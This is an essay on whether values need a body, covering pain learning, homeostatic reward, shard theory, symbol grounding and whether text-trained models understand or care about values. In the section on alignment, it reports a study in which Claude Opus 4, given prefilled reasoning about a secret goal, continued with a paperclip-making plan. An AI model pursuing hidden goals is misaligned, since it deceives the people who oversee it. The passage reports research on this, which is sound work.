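# Do Values Need a Body? Pain, Interoception and Values in Humans and Text-Trained Models

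## What does it mean to say that human values rest on the body?

A child who touches a hot stove pulls her hand back, cries, and keeps away from the stove afterwards. Nobody has to tell her that burns are bad. A large language model, the kind of program behind Claude and ChatGPT, can warn a visitor about the stove just as the child can, but it has no hand and has never been burned. Its training text includes medical textbooks, safety leaflets and many first-hand accounts of burns, and from these it can explain what a burn does to skin and advise someone on treating one.

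Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much this difference matters for honesty, fairness and not hurting people, as opposed to stoves. One camp holds that human values grow out of pain, hunger, touch and emotion, and that a system whose values come from text lacks whatever gives values their meaning or force. The other says that language already contains usable concepts of good and bad, and that people learn most of their own values through talk. The question has become practical because companies now try to give such systems values and also give them real work.

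### Pain, feeling and value

When the child burns herself, nerve endings in her fingertips respond to the heat and send signals to the spinal cord and brain. This is nociception, the nervous system's detection of actual or threatened tissue damage. Pain is the experience, and either can occur without the other. A patient under general anaesthetic still has nociception while the surgeon cuts, but feels nothing, and some people report pain where doctors can find no damage. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) gives the definition now used by the International Association for the Study of Pain: an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. A burn hurts without any teaching, but the notes to the definition add that people learn the concept of pain through their life experiences.

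Interoception is the sensing and interpretation of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, hunger and temperature. Most of it never reaches awareness, according to the entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. It serves homeostasis, the regulation that keeps conditions such as blood sugar, water and temperature within the range an organism needs to stay alive. When a person runs short of water, for example, the brain registers the shortage, and the person gets thirsty and looks for a drink. But according to the same entry, hunger tracks blood sugar only weakly, and the habit of eating at usual mealtimes does much to bring it on even when nutrients have not dropped.

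Emotion is harder to define, because researchers do not agree on what it is. *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* (Rust, 2026) starts from a textbook definition of emotion as an immediate positive or negative response to thoughts or events, made up of a change in the body (a faster heartbeat), a behaviour (running away) and a conscious feeling. Nearly everyone accepts that such states have valence, meaning that they are pleasant or unpleasant and never neutral. Only some schemes count pain and hunger as emotions. William James, the nineteenth-century psychologist best known for tying emotion to bodily reactions, allowed exceptions such as the delight of solving a problem. The encyclopedia's entry on interoception likewise describes a clear link between bodily sensation and disgust, but a much less clear one between bodily sensation and guilt. This is a problem for the view that morality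 is rooted in bodily sensation, since guilt is the more moral of the two emotions.

A value is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes or acts over others and to choose accordingly. This definition deliberately omits feeling, since including it would settle the dispute in advance. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) uses a less demanding definition, "systematic preferences", by which a language model plainly has values of a sort.

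Cognitive empathy is knowing what someone else feels, and affective empathy is being moved by it. *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* illustrates cognitive empathy with a stranger in tears. An onlooker can work out that the stranger is sad without feeling sad or caring. The two kinds of empathy also influence each other, and *The Dual Facets of Emotion Perception in Adult Attachment Representations*, a review of attachment research, describes them as only partly separable. A model that identifies the sadness in a message has shown cognitive empathy, but that does not settle whether it has anything like affective empathy.

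### How a language model comes by its values

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a neural network over a very large amount of text (books, news, code, forum threads) and adjust its billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions of what comes next. Good prediction requires a lot of knowledge. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a program can continue correctly only if it has some ability to multiply. Their other example, which bears more directly on values, is a short story that a Claude model completed. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and David, torn between friendship and ambition, gives her a lukewarm reference. They argue that the model has to represent what Linda and David each believe and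 want in order to write this. Pretraining rewards the model only for accurate prediction, not for kindness.

In post-training, developers turn the predictor into an assistant. They give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the network so that helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies become more likely and harmful ones less so. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains it on material that includes *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a long description of the character the company wants Claude to have, and reports that the document's content "directly shapes" Claude's behaviour. Marks and colleagues favour the view that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the network learned to imitate. That would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when a user asks why humans crave sugar. Marks and colleagues are unsure how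 complete this account is, and leave open whether post-training also gives the network goals that do not belong to the character.

Besides reading and writing text, current models take in images, run code and use other software, and *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes models that plan and carry out physical tasks such as opening a cabinet. "Text-trained" therefore describes where a model's values mainly come from, not everything it does. Kadambi and colleagues, who include the neurologist Antonio Damasio, call this kind of contact with the surroundings external embodiment. Internal embodiment, which they would like to build into future models, means monitoring one's own internal state and keeping it steady, as a body does with its temperature. A camera or a robot arm supplies only the external kind, because it gives the model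 nothing that it could run short of.

### Four claims under one slogan

People who say that values rest on the body may mean any of four things, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

According to the *reward claim*, values originate in bodily signals, which supply the first rewards and punishments, and learning builds the rest on them. In Heylighen's evolutionary version, natural selection favoured animals with an internal substitute for selection itself, because an animal that could find out about poison only by dying of it would leave few descendants. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can act. Pain is another such substitute. Donald Campbell, who founded evolutionary epistemology, called them vicarious selectors. Selectors that evolved later let animals anticipate harm further ahead, so someone who sees a thorn bush can imagine the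 scratches and walk round it without feeling pain. In humans, beliefs and social norms extend this hierarchy of selectors. Theories of learning have to explain how a signal becomes a value. One of them, shard theory, treats values as learned influences on decisions that become active in contexts like those in which they led to reward.

Even if all of this is true of people, it doesn't settle whether machines need a body to have values, because there may be other ways to acquire them.

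The stronger *understanding claim* is that without bodily experience, one does not grasp what value words mean. Kadambi and colleagues write that models parse "hunger" "without ever knowing need", and they call the models' understanding statistical. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett made the point more broadly at a 2019 conference in Paris, saying that "there is a piece of your body in every concept that you make". That would include the concepts of cruelty and fairness. But Barrett was describing how human brains form concepts. We would need a separate argument to show that a concept formed in some other way is defective, or that the bodily part of the concept is what people use to judge an act cruel.

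According to the *motivation claim*, an agent may understand values perfectly well but not act on them dependably without bodily feeling to support them. Heylighen also takes this position, though he accepts that language models absorb human values from text and imitate human value judgements "with remarkable fidelity". He sees the results as only "acquired preferences". In his view, the models lack the network of bodily selectors that gives biological values their persistence and force when no user is asking for anything. His doubt concerns motivational anchoring (what gives a represented value a stable influence on action) more than semantic grounding (what connects a word to the thing it is about).

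Heylighen supports this by arguing that if the electricity failed, an AI system would stop and do nothing to restore it. This fits a chatbot that stops after each answer, but it applies less well to an agent that works for a day on one instruction and gets around obstacles. That persistence may still come from the instruction rather than from any value the agent holds.

Unlike the others, the *body-interests claim* holds that the body has interests of its own that the brain does not represent. Its main advocate is the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller.

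### Miller's case for the body's own values

Miller made the argument in 2022 as a criticism of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. He thought alignment researchers focused on the brain's preferences, which people can state or reveal through their choices, and forgot the rest of the body, which makes up 98 per cent of a person's weight.

Miller starts by noting that engineers readily describe a thermostat as having the goal of keeping a house within a temperature range, though nobody supposes that it feels anything. If that is fair, then every mechanism that regulates blood pressure or blood glucose also has a goal, which it got from evolution. The brain has no access to most of these goals. If it did, Miller points out, nobody would have needed to dissect cadavers to learn anatomy, and immunology would have arrived centuries earlier.

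Cancer is perhaps Miller's clearest example. Cells often mutate and begin to replicate uncontrollably, and the body has evolved many defences against them. Most people have no idea that these defences are at work every day. An AI system that served only the preferences a person could express would ignore them, so Miller concludes that it would not be fully aligned with that person. Because people can't fully report what their bodies need, he looks to evolutionary medicine, and perhaps biomedical sensors, for that information.

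This seems right as a warning, since people overlook many things that can kill them and a medical AI should know about those things. But it has a problem as an account of values. A thermostat's setting doesn't give anyone a reason to keep the house warm, and an organ's "goal" doesn't give anyone a reason to act unless something makes that goal matter. The obvious candidate is the person, who would rather not die of cancer and would want her body's defences to work if she knew about them. In that case the value is hers, and the physiology is information she lacked.

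Miller's own exceptions support the same conclusion. He allows that an AI might rightly honour a dying patient's written wish to stop treatment even while her body is still struggling to survive. He also brings up the gene's-eye view of evolution, which holds that the rest of the body exists to help the sex cells make copies. Very few people would want a machine to enforce that goal for them.

None of this shows that an AI needs a body, either. Miller is asking for detailed knowledge of physiology. Much of it is already published, and a system that cared about people in a general way would have reason to look it up and to be careful where published knowledge is incomplete. For the same reason, his suggestion that alignment may have to wait for a fine-grained science of the body seems too strong. The reward, understanding and motivation claims don't depend on his claim, because they are about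 how anyone comes to have values, while his is about what human values ought to include.

### Why it matters for alignment

Many animals look after their kin, but people are the only known agents that reliably come to care about one another on anything like the scale that alignment requires. A child's genes provide some crude rewards and a capacity to learn, her upbringing provides much of the rest, and she usually comes to care about other people without anyone having engineered it. This is the most encouraging example available to anyone who hopes that training could do the same for a neural network.

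How strongly the human case suggests that networks could have values depends on what makes people care about one another. Suppose a girl cares about her brother's pain because she has felt pain herself and because her own stomach tightens when he screams. Then a network with no pain and no stomach lacks what made her care, and the inference from people to networks is much weaker. If she cares because of learning, language and other people's approval, the network may have most of what caring requires.

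Lacking a body might also make models less dangerous in some ways. Heylighen argues that the urge to dominate comes from competition under natural selection, and that language models have no such history, so fears that they will want to enslave or exterminate humanity are misplaced. This doesn't follow even on his own terms, because if models absorb human values from text, they can also absorb ambition and revenge. Marks and colleagues report a small case in which the opening words of Claude Opus 4's reasoning were written for it and mentioned a secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a familiar goal in stories of AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that this goal came from post-training. Because the opening words led the model toward naming a secret goal, the case is poor evidence of what a model would do unprompted, but it does show that text can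 supply the content of a goal without a body.

There is also a strong case that values need no body. Beyond food, warmth and comfort, people learn most of what they value from parents, stories, laws and arguments, and few of those who condemn torture have undergone it. To predict the written record of all this well, a system has to model what people believe, want and fear. Training can then reward it for acting on those concepts, as Anthropic attempts when it asks Claude to draw on "the full richness and subtlety" of human ethical practice. If the system still acts well under pressure, it is hard to say what feeling pain would have added.

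## How does a bodily signal become a value?

If the first rewards and punishments come from the body, some process has to turn a moment of pain into a disposition that lasts for years. Researchers usually describe this process with reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how an agent can use reward and punishment to learn which actions to choose.

### Learning from a burn

The child at the stove goes through most of the process in a few seconds. Her pain is a negative primary reward. "Primary" means that she didn't have to learn to find it bad, and researchers in this field use "reward" for both good and bad outcomes. She had expected little to happen when she touched the stove, so the difference between what she expected and what she felt, called the prediction error, is large. This error drives her learning.

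Suppose someone starts by expecting 0 from touching a stove, a burn is worth −10, and each experience moves her expectation halfway towards what happened. The first burn produces an error of −10, which lowers her expectation to −5. The second produces an error of only −5, which lowers it to −7.5. Once she fully expects the burn, she learns nothing from another one. *Pain, decisions, and actions* describes experiments in which painful heat follows a harmless shape until people fear the shape, and they learn more from surprising heat than from expected heat. The error can also be positive, when the outcome is better than expected. In an example from *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain*, a patient finds some weeks after knee surgery that bending the knee no longer hurts, and learns that the movement is safe again.

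The child also did other things before the burn. She walked into the kitchen, looked at the glowing ring and perhaps sang. Working out which of these to blame is the problem of credit assignment. In the standard method that Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, set out, the value of an act includes the value of the situation it leads to:

prediction error = reward + γ × (value of the best next act) − (value expected from this act)

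Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With repetition, the earlier acts that reliably lead to the burn also acquire negative value, so she comes to stop well before her hand is over the ring. Neuroscientists have long associated such errors with brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons in the midbrain.

What she has learned can then keep affecting her behavior without any pain. *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli* reports an experiment in which people had to give up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear. They still avoided it after 324 trials in which the bad outcome never occurred. The avoidance weakened during the task, and large rewards reduced it, but a surprising amount remained at the end. This is already something like a small value, although one laboratory task can't show that it would last.

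### Why food stops being rewarding

None of this explains why food or pain counts as a reward in the first place. Reinforcement learning usually takes rewards as given, like the points in a video game. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed to calculate them from the state of the body. Each regulated variable, such as glucose or temperature, has a set point, and the drive D measures how far the body is from all its set points together:

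D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

In this formula h is the current level of a variable and h* is its set point, while n and m control how steeply the drive grows as the body moves away. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

With a single need, setting n = 4 and m = 2 makes the drive equal to the square of the shortfall. Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a meal adds 20.

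| Level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 100 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

The same food gives a hungry animal three times as much reward as a slightly hungry one, and for a full animal it is a punishment. An animal that starts at 60 can gain at most 1,600 in total from eating, because that is all the drive there is to remove. It gains nothing overall by starving itself so that it can eat again, because it loses at least as much reward getting hungry as it regains by eating. An agent that received 20 points per meal regardless of its state would have no reason to stop eating.

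When an animal has two needs, the same formula makes each need reduce the reward for meeting the other. Keramati and Gutkin's everyday example is that nobody plays chess on an empty stomach. Water that removes a thirst of 20 gives a reward of 400 if the animal isn't hungry, but only about 49 if it is also 40 short of energy.

They also proved that an agent which maximises its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less, will keep its body as close to the set points as it can, with later deviations discounted in the same way. The result depends on the discount because without it only the first and last states would matter, and a route that nearly killed the animal would score the same as a direct one.

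But an animal can't wait for digestion to find out whether eating was a good idea, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that taste and smell supply an estimate of what the food will do. This fits an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. How soon they were sated, however, depended on the total amount of water, whichever way it arrived. So even when thirst drives learning, the animal learns from an estimate of what its body is about to get. That estimate can be wrong, as with saccharin, which tastes rewarding but contains no energy.

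To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin give very tasty food a bonus that doesn't depend on need. In the example above, a bonus of 500 would raise the third meal's reward from −400 to +100, and the animal would eat until it reached 120. Its want would still have a limit, but that limit would be above the level its body needs.

Most of the support for the theory comes from simulations that reproduce known animal behaviour, though *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extends the theory to the brain's response to salt. The theory is a convincing account of appetite, but it is less clear how well it applies to values such as honesty, which the body cannot run short of as it can of water. In the theory, such a value would have to become rewarding the way money does, by first predicting other rewards.

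### Pain as a teaching signal

Learning from pain is difficult in a way that learning from food is not, because some mistakes are fatal. An animal that needed several falls to learn to avoid cliffs would probably die before it learned. Ben Seymour, a neuroscientist at Oxford, has studied the mathematics of this problem for two decades. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025), a review of the field, describes pain as partly a perception of the body's state and partly a punishment signal for credit assignment.

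An ordinary reinforcement learner adds pain and reward into a single total, so a large enough reward cancels an early injury. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated agent a second system that learned only where pain occurred and pushed the agent to withdraw. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal worth +1, and each painful square on the way subtracted 0.1. A moderate push reduced the total pain but slowed learning. A very strong push made the agent lose track of the goal, and it did badly on both measures. The best compromise was to make the push stronger when the agent was more uncertain, so that it was cautious in unfamiliar surroundings and bolder later.

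In another maze, the agent could take an easy reward of 0.1 or go through at least 0.5 of pain to reach a reward of 1. The stronger the push away from pain, the less the agent learned about the larger reward. Mahajan and colleagues describe the separate memory of pain as "un-erasable", and accept that it makes an agent miss some rewards that would outweigh the pain. They then asked 28 people in virtual reality to touch or draw back from jellyfish, some of which led to pain. A model with the adjustable push captured their choices and reaction times. The experiment was small and meant only as a basic test, but if the idea is right, it helps to explain why some learned aversions persist even when a larger reward is available.

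Pain also protects an injury after the danger has passed. Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026), in *Homeostasis after injury*, treat lasting pain as the brain's belief that a part of the body is still damaged, which they admit is a substantial simplification. In their simulation, a person with a bad back must decide whether to resume normal activity, which is worth 100 if the back has healed and −400 if it hasn't. She can also test her back by moving, which carries a penalty of 4 if she is still injured but helps her learn whether it has healed. An agent with these numbers tests its back, finds that it has healed and resumes normal activity. When the penalty for testing is raised to 16, the agent prefers to do nothing, learns very little, and goes on believing in an injury that no longer exists. This is a possible route to chronic pain, in which a protective disposition persists after the injury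 that justified it has healed.

Someone burned by one stove needs to avoid touching other hot stoves too. *Value generalization in human avoidance learning* tested how far avoidance spreads by showing people images that resembled a painful one but had never come with pain. The 26 people tested in a brain scanner avoided these lookalikes 18 percentage points more often than safe images. In an online group of 482, who faced a loss instead of pain, the difference was 35 points. The two set-ups differed too much to compare the sizes of the effects, but avoidance evidently spreads with losses as well as pain.

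Pain can lead people to avoid things that have never hurt them. Which things they avoid can depend on what they have been taught about the world, as well as on resemblance to what hurt. In *Generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior based on de novo categorical knowledge*, people first learned to sort arm movements into categories. One group's categories put similar movements together, and the other's put dissimilar ones together. One movement then became painful. When both groups moved on to movements that had never hurt, their avoidance followed the categories they had learned.

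Fear can also spread through what a person expects of their own behavior. In the formula for prediction error, entering the kitchen is safe because the best next act is to leave the stove alone. Mahajan and Seymour describe a pessimistic variant that also gives some weight to the worst next act. If touching the stove is worth −10, leaving it alone is worth 0 and γ is 0.9, a child who weights the two equally will value entering the kitchen at −4.5. Entering has never hurt her, but she doesn't trust herself to leave the stove alone. Researchers use this variant to model anxiety.

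The skin also sends positive signals. Some of its nerve fibres respond to affective touch, the pleasant touch of stroking or cuddling. Physiologists have reason to class this touch as interoception, along with pain and temperature. If a baby finds it rewarding without being taught, the same learning rule would attach value to whoever provides it.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, used these ingredients in a 2022 account of human values in general. Their main example is a baby who drinks juice. The taste of sugar triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever the baby was doing and thinking just before, such as reaching for a juice pouch. The next time it sees a pouch, it is more likely to reach. As it learns more about its surroundings, the same influence also leads it to crawl off to find a pouch it can't see. Pope and Turner call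 this influence a shard. When active, it favours plans that the baby expects to end in juice. An adult has many shards, which compete to determine her decisions.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives a social example. Seeing a friend smile is rewarding, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. Enough of these events leave the person with a lasting tendency to favour the friendship.

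On this view, the person ends up wanting the juice or the friend, not the reward, which only shaped her. This makes the view attractive, because most people who love their friends would refuse a drug that gave them the pleasant feeling but ended the friendship. The view also implies that a value that began in the body may no longer need it. *Shard Theory*, an overview by another researcher, presents the idea as a research programme about reinforcement learners of any kind, including artificial ones, so the body is one source of reinforcement among others.

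Pope and Turner describe their theory in words and give no equation for which shards will form or how strong they will be. *The heritability of human values* draws on behaviour genetics to argue against the theory, because genetic influence on people's values is hard to reconcile with the idea that they learn them almost from scratch. I doubt that heritability settles the matter, since genes can affect how a brain learns without specifying what it learns. Mathematical ability, for example, is also heritable, but that doesn't mean the genome encodes algebra.

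### Byrnes's two subsystems

The smile in CHAI's example raises a harder problem. An innate mechanism can easily detect sugar on the tongue, but people also find a friend's recovery from an illness rewarding, and no sensory receptor detects that directly.

Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute gives his current answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts with random connections and learns within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on circuits that the genes specify and supplies the primary rewards. His clearest example of such a circuit, in the earlier essay *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that responds to undernourishment. It produces the feeling of hunger,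 starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

Everything a person knows about her friends is in the Learning Subsystem, as a vast set of unlabelled patterns. The genes can't contain an instruction to react when "my friend is hurt" becomes active, because that pattern didn't exist when the genes were fixed, and it differs from brain to brain. Turner made the same argument in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. He also argues that an innate circuit couldn't rely on finding everyone's concept of a person in roughly the same place, because people blind from birth develop very different functional areas and still care about others. In August 2022 Turner put the chance that the genome has access to several such mental events at about 3 per cent.

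Some cases have a simple solution. Goslings follow whatever they imprinted on between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. As Byrnes explains it, a crude innate detector picks out something roughly like a mother, even if it is a boot, and a learning circuit stores that object's detailed appearance and then stops updating. Fear of spiders works in a similar way. The brainstem reacts to small skittering shapes, and a predictor in the Learning Subsystem learns which thoughts go with the reaction. After that, a person tenses when someone says there is a spider behind her, even though she can't see it.

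A friend's pain is more difficult, because there is nothing that all cases of it look like.

### Interoception as the link

Byrnes proposes that innate circuits can detect feelings but can't interpret thoughts. The Steering Subsystem can't use the information that a friend is looking at a saxophone, but it can respond to signals about arousal, pain, body temperature and goosebumps. As a child grows up, predictors in her brain learn which patterns in her cortex go with her own pain. The training is easy because signals from her body show whether each prediction was right.

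Now her friend falls off a bicycle. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, innate detectors for faces and voices signal that she is attending to another person, which turns her attention away from her own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. The parts of her cortex that normally represent how she feels then represent pain, because pain fits the scene. The predictor trained on her own pain responds. Because the signal for "another person" is on at the same moment, the Steering Subsystem can treat the pain as her friend's. It can then make the thought of his pain unpleasant to her, and she learns from that unpleasantness in the ordinary way.

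This mechanism can produce either compassion or spite, depending on a further signal that marks the other person as friend or enemy. A friend's pain registers as bad, while an enemy's registers as good. Byrnes regards the two-part division as secure and feels "pretty good" about the brief switch of attention, but calls the specific circuits for compassion and spite oversimplified at best. No experiment has yet identified these circuits in a human brain. Rats free trapped companions, which might suggest something similar, but Byrnes points out that they may simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

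Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, gave interoception an even larger role in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that animals regulated their bodies and pursued food and mates long before they had a cortex, so evolution only had to connect the new learning machinery to the old control circuits, rather than find goals among newly learned concepts. He thought this connection runs largely through bodily sensation. When someone recognizes a lion, for example, her body changes chemically, she senses the changes, and her brain learns to plan around them. Someone who replied accepted the general point about evolution but couldn't see how it made love for one's family any easier to explain. That objection seems fair, since loyalty to a brother may have no particular bodily signature, while fear of lions has an obvious one.

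Even if Byrnes and Kulveit are right, they have described how evolution got around having to fix the rewards before the concepts existed. People who train a language model don't face this problem in the same form, because they can read a reply to someone whose friend is hurt and reward the model for being kind. However, they reward the reply, not the model's concept of a friend. Turner's essay starts from the fact that nobody can say in advance where a trained network will store its concept of a tree, and the same is true of its concept of a friend.

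## Is understanding a value the same as being moved by it?

Even if a language model has a concept of a friend, we can't tell from this whether it would go to any trouble for one. Semantic grounding concerns whether an agent has the concept, and motivational anchoring concerns whether it dependably acts on it. An agent can have both, only one, or neither.

A woman who sees her neighbour kick his dog knows that this is cruel and wants it to stop, so she both understands the value and is moved by it. A con man who preys on lonely widowers may understand kindness as well as she does, since he imitates it for a living, but he has no wish to be kind. Philosophers often compare people with psychopathy to him. Patients with pain asymbolia similarly recognise their own pain but do not mind it. Conversely, a well-trained dog leaves the roast on the table alone even when it is hungry, though it has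 no idea of property. A dictionary contains an accurate definition of cruelty but neither understands it nor is moved by it.

Some people think a language model is most like a very large dictionary and doubt that it understands values, while others think it is most like a con man and doubt that it cares about them.

### From a dictionary to an octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese with nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where looking up a word only leads to more words. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, by drawing on that language and her knowledge of the world. But someone learning her first language this way would never find out what any of the words meant. Harnad thought that a computer that only manipulates symbols by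 rules is in the same position, because its symbols have meaning only for the people who read them, like the words in a book.

His solution was to connect a small set of basic words to the senses. By looking at many horses, an agent learns which features distinguish them from mules and donkeys, and it learns to recognise stripes in the same way. If someone then tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, the word "zebra" is grounded through "horse" and "stripes", and the agent can recognise the first zebra it meets.

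If that is right, understanding values may require very little from the body. Suppose cruelty means causing pain on purpose and without good reason. An agent that already understood "pain", "cause", "purpose" and "reason" could learn "cruelty" from this definition, just as it learned "zebra". But it would still need some other way to learn "pain", which seems to be one of the basic words.

Harnad's argument depends on the premise that the connection to the world must come through the learner's own senses. He originally aimed it at programs that follow explicit rules, and he hoped that neural networks would supply the missing sensory categories. Language models are neural networks, but many of them have learned only from text. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) therefore still denies that ChatGPT understands what it writes. He adds that understanding a sentence feels like something, and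 that ChatGPT lacks feeling too. However, he admits that nobody knows why a robot that could do everything people do, with objects as well as words, would also need to feel.

Bender and Koller (2020) presented the best-known modern version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Text contains many examples of e but none of i, so they conclude that a model trained only on text cannot learn the pairs, however much text it is given.

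They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one castaway replies to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in his place. It handles small talk well, but when the other castaway describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions, it can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her, she asks how to make a weapon from the couple of sticks she has, and the octopus has no idea what she is talking about.

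Few people dispute that the meaning of "coconut" has something to do with coconuts, although some philosophers hold that a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other words. The premise that text contains too little information to connect words with things is more doubtful. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière pointed out that by 2023 models often gave plausible answers to such questions, so they retold the story with an octopus that the castaways might never detect. This version relies on the intuition that the replies would be meaningless even if they were always good. That intuition is harder to test than a prediction that the replies will fail.

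Bender and Koller also limit their claim to systems that learn only from the form of language. They accept that a model might learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from conversations that record whether the listener understood. They make a partial exception for code that comes with tests of what each program should output. Today's assistants learn from images and from people's ratings of their replies, so the argument applies to text-only pretraining much more than to the finished assistants.

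### Can training connect words to things?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, found five uses of the word "grounding" in this debate. Sensorimotor grounding, which was Harnad's solution, links a word to sights, sounds and movements that the same system represents. Referential grounding links a word to the thing it refers to. They argue that only referential grounding solves the grounding problem, because linking the word "dog" to an image of a dog doesn't explain what makes the image about dogs.

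To show the difference, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect the word "dog" with barking, fur and the movements of throwing a stick. But like a language model, it would have learned about dogs only from records of other people's contact with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the network would have far more information about the world than text provides, but they regard this as a difference of degree.

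In their view, a representation gets its reference from a combination of information and history. A neuron that evolution selected for detecting edges in a visual scene sometimes responds when there is no edge, and it then misrepresents the scene. Smoke carries information about fire, but it wasn't selected to do so, so it can't misrepresent whether there is a fire.

A language model gets its information through people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it because we have heard or read about it. The history of selection comes mainly from post-training, in which raters reward answers for being true. Internal states survive this training because they carry information about how things are, so when they lead to a false answer, they have failed at what training selected them for. In a 2026 Brains Blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add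 that predicting text may sometimes be enough without post-training. Networks that learn only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces.

On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Attaching a language model to a robot does not help the model's words refer if a separate controller handles the movement. It can help if training selects the model's own internal states because they guide successful action, as happens in some recent robots.

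One commenter on the blog post objected that a thermometer also correlates with temperature, and that adding more complicated causes will never produce understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that it will, only that a model's internal states can be about things. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different objection to this limited claim, asking what reference achieves if it is no evidence of understanding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is what matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

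Value words raise a further difficulty. Raters can check a model's answer about uranium against the facts, but when the model describes a joke as cruel, the only check in training is usually whether the raters agree. An internal state that survives this training might be about cruelty or about what raters call cruel. To find out which, researchers would need cases where the two differ, such as a kind of cruelty that most raters overlook.

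### Chalmers on thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) addresses a more general version of the argument, which holds that language models cannot genuinely think because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. He thinks models may have a sense, since text input could count as one, but he mainly disputes the claim that thought requires senses. He counts interoception as a sense, so his reply also applies to the view that all thought depends on the body.

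Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or mental images. It could still think that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. There is no obvious contradiction in this, and he argues that what we can coherently conceive is possible unless we find a reason it isn't. One such reason would be that all concepts are built from sensory experience, but Chalmers replies that the evidence supports only the claim that some are. Critics can still reject the inference from conceivability to possibility, and he accepts that science might yet discover a hidden connection between thought and the senses.

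If the pure thinker can also use language, it can think about much more. After reading enough sentences about Barack Obama, it can think about him in the way that people who know him only from newspapers do. But Chalmers says that such a thinker could not fully possess the concepts "red", "loud" or "painful". It would be like Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour and can talk about red correctly, but she has never seen it.

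So the understanding claim may well be true of "painful", but it may not extend to "cruel". To recognise torture, one has to know that people hate pain and will do almost anything to escape it, and text contains plenty of information about that. Chalmers doubts that leaving her room would let Mary answer any new questions if she already reasoned perfectly. Someone who thinks the body is essential will reply that pain is bad because of how it feels, so a thinker who doesn't know the feeling can't know what is wrong with torture. That is a serious objection, particularly when it comes to judging how bad one pain is compared with another, but it seems less convincing as a reason to think that the thinker couldn't tell torture from surgery.

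### Does a moral judgement come with a motive?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone could fully understand what is wrong with torture and still not care. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motive, however weak, to do it, though laziness or fear can outweigh that motive. Externalists say that a person can sincerely make the judgement and have no motive at all.

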